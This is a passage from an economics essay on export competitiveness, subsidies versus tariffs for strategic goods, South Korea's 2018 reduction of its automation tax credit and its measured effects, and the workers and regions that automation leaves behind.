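A country that already employs nearly everyone can't produce more for export unless it uses less at home. If its currency falls and nothing else changes, extra foreign orders push up wages and prices until the price advantage is gone. To keep that advantage, the government has to raise taxes or cut spending so that people consume less. In the long run, then, a cheaper currency and wage restraint have much the same effect on the country's workers, who make more goods for foreigners and buy fewer for themselves.

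### Subsidies, public purchasing and allies

A government that wants a domestic supply of a few strategic goods can pay the difference between the domestic price and the import price, without making a whole industry competitive. Suppose a country buys a million of the $100 products a year and wants 200,000 of them from a source that a hostile government can't cut off.

| Source of the 200,000 units | Price of each | Extra cost a year |
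|---|---|---|
| An ally | $110 | $2 million |
| An automated home factory | $125 | $5 million |
| A home factory without the machine | $225 | $25 million |

Automation cuts the bill by four fifths, but even the last option raises the country's spending on the product by only 25%. A government might well pay that for vaccines or munitions, but it could not do so for all manufactured goods.

Krugman prefers subsidies to tariffs in nearly every case. With a 25% tariff on this product, buyers would pay $25 more for each of the million units, although the government would collect $20 million of that as revenue. People would buy fewer, and factories that use the product as a component would have higher costs. Voters can see a subsidy in the budget and ask whether the industry is worth it, while the expense of a tariff is hidden. Krugman makes exceptions, because a government can impose a tariff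 quickly when imports surge, and because he thinks the American green-energy subsidies of 2022 would never have got through Congress without rules that favoured American products.

Public purchasing can help create an industry that later competes abroad, as well as pay a price difference. Military orders helped create the American aircraft industry, which went on to sell to airlines worldwide. But the armed forces needed the aircraft and so had reason to insist on quality, a check that is missing when a government buys goods just to support their makers.

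Buying from allies looks cheapest in the table, and the Consumer Technology Association considered it feasible for electronics. But allies may depend on the same rival, as Mexico's computer assemblers do for circuit boards. Chinese limits on rare earths hit Japan and Europe as well as the United States. Allies can also fall out, and Krugman thinks Europeans now have reason to be nervous about depending on American technology and weapons.

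### South Korea's smaller tax credit

Governments can also change how fast firms automate. South Korea, which has more robots per factory worker than any other country, has given firms a tax credit for automated equipment since 2002. The credit repays part of the purchase price on top of the normal write-off. For manufacturers it was worth more than all other investment credits combined, roughly $430 million in 2019. A new government that wanted to reduce inequality cut the credit for larger firms from 2018, and newspapers called the change a robot tax.

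| Size of firm | Credit until 2017 | Credit from 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 7% | 7% |
| Medium | 5% | 3% |
| Large | 3% | 1% |

Large firms never had the 7% rate, though ITIF describes this as a cut from 7% to 3% for them. The rates in the table come from Braun (2026), *Essays on the real Effects of Taxation*, and match those in The Korea Times' *Don't tax the robot* (2025).

Braun's account is a later version of a study by Holtmann, Braun and colleagues (2025), *Investment effects of a quasi-robot tax*. The study compared robot installations in Korea with those in the same industries in Japan, which has similar incomes and also uses many robots. After Korea cut the credit, its industries installed 28% to 30% fewer robots than the comparison with Japan would predict. Within Korea, installations fell most in industries where more firms lost part of their credit.

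That is a surprisingly large response to a small change. Losing two percentage points of credit on the $150,000 robot system from the earlier example costs a firm $3,000, which adds less than 8 cents to an hourly cost of $6. But firms do seem to react to tax breaks more strongly than such small sums would explain. Braun cites research in which ending an accelerated write-off, worth slightly less than two points of the Korean credit, reduced investment by 17% to 20%.

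Cutbacks by electronics firms and carmakers probably also contributed to the fall. *Korea hits new record*, from the International Federation of Robotics, attributes a 5% drop in Korean installations in 2018 to lower purchases by these industries, which bought 82% of the country's robots. It also notes that the trade dispute between the United States and China was affecting South Korea. The comparison with Japan accounts for a worldwide slump in electronics, but not for one that hit Korean companies harder. Braun also dates the start of the decline to 2017, when firms that expected a smaller credit should have been hurrying to buy. The direction of the effect is believable, but the 28% is better read as an upper estimate.

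The Korean government had slowed automation but not stopped it. Even after the drop, factories were buying robots faster than they retired them, and the number in use rose 10% in 2018.

Workers gained little. The 2025 version of the study reported that affected firms hired more people, but in Braun's version the average effect on employment is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Only firms with easy access to finance hired more, while firms short of cash invested less. Braun also cites research by Kang and colleagues on firms with yearly revenue of 50 to 200 billion won (very roughly $40 million to $150 million), where employment rose by about 3.8% but earnings per worker fell.

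The country may not have lost much by having fewer robots either. At the firms with easy access to finance, sales and profits improved after the cut, which suggests that the larger credit had led them to buy robots they did not need. *Implications of Artificial Intelligence and Robots for Employment and Labor Productivity* (Park and Shin, 2025) likewise found that Korean firms that adopted robots did not become more productive, though they employed more people, at first mostly temporary staff. Firms that adopted AI did become more productive, but a smaller share of their income went to workers. Korea already has a thousand robots for every 10,000 factory workers and may have little left to gain from subsidising more, so its result is a poor guide to what a similar cut would do in the United States or Mexico.

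### The people and regions left behind

Friedman ended his 1994 review with an argument about national power rather than living standards. Poor countries can't protect their allies or spread their values, he wrote, so Americans should want to outpace their rivals as well as do well themselves. The economic historian Robert Skidelsky questioned this kind of reasoning in Project Syndicate's *Automation and American Leadership* in 2018. Many people assume that disrupted labour markets are an inevitable and even welcome sign of a competitive country, but he asked whether governments should pursue national power through the economy when so many workers and places lose by it.

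Supporters of automation answer that falling behind hurts workers too. ITIF's *Hyundai Motor's Humanoid Robot Debate and Korea's Real AI Challenge* (2026) argues that slower adoption doesn't preserve jobs in the long run, because companies build their next factories where productivity can rise faster. American towns that lost their factories to Chinese imports are evidence of this danger. But the French and American studies of robots found that automation also led to job losses, so workers may lose their jobs either way.

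The length of the "long run" matters a great deal to that worker. Suppose a factory employs 100 people. If it automates now, it keeps 40 of them permanently. If it doesn't, it keeps all 100 for six years and then closes. Over ten years, automating provides 400 worker-years of employment and refusing provides 600. The totals are equal after 15 years, and by year 20 automating is ahead by 800 to 600. A 58-year-old machinist would do better if the factory waited, though the machinist's grandchildren might do better if it automated.

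An automated factory also keeps paying taxes, unlike a closed one, and a government could use that money for pensions, retraining or new employers in the same town. Skidelsky's objection is strongest when the government doesn't do this. The American workers displaced in the 2000s lived in a country whose total income kept growing, but most of them received little of the increase.

ITIF's warning applies only where production can move. In hospitals, schools and care homes, a government can slow automation, or favour tools that assist staff over machines that replace them, without sending the jobs abroad. Its citizens face higher prices or taxes, or longer waits for treatment, as a result.
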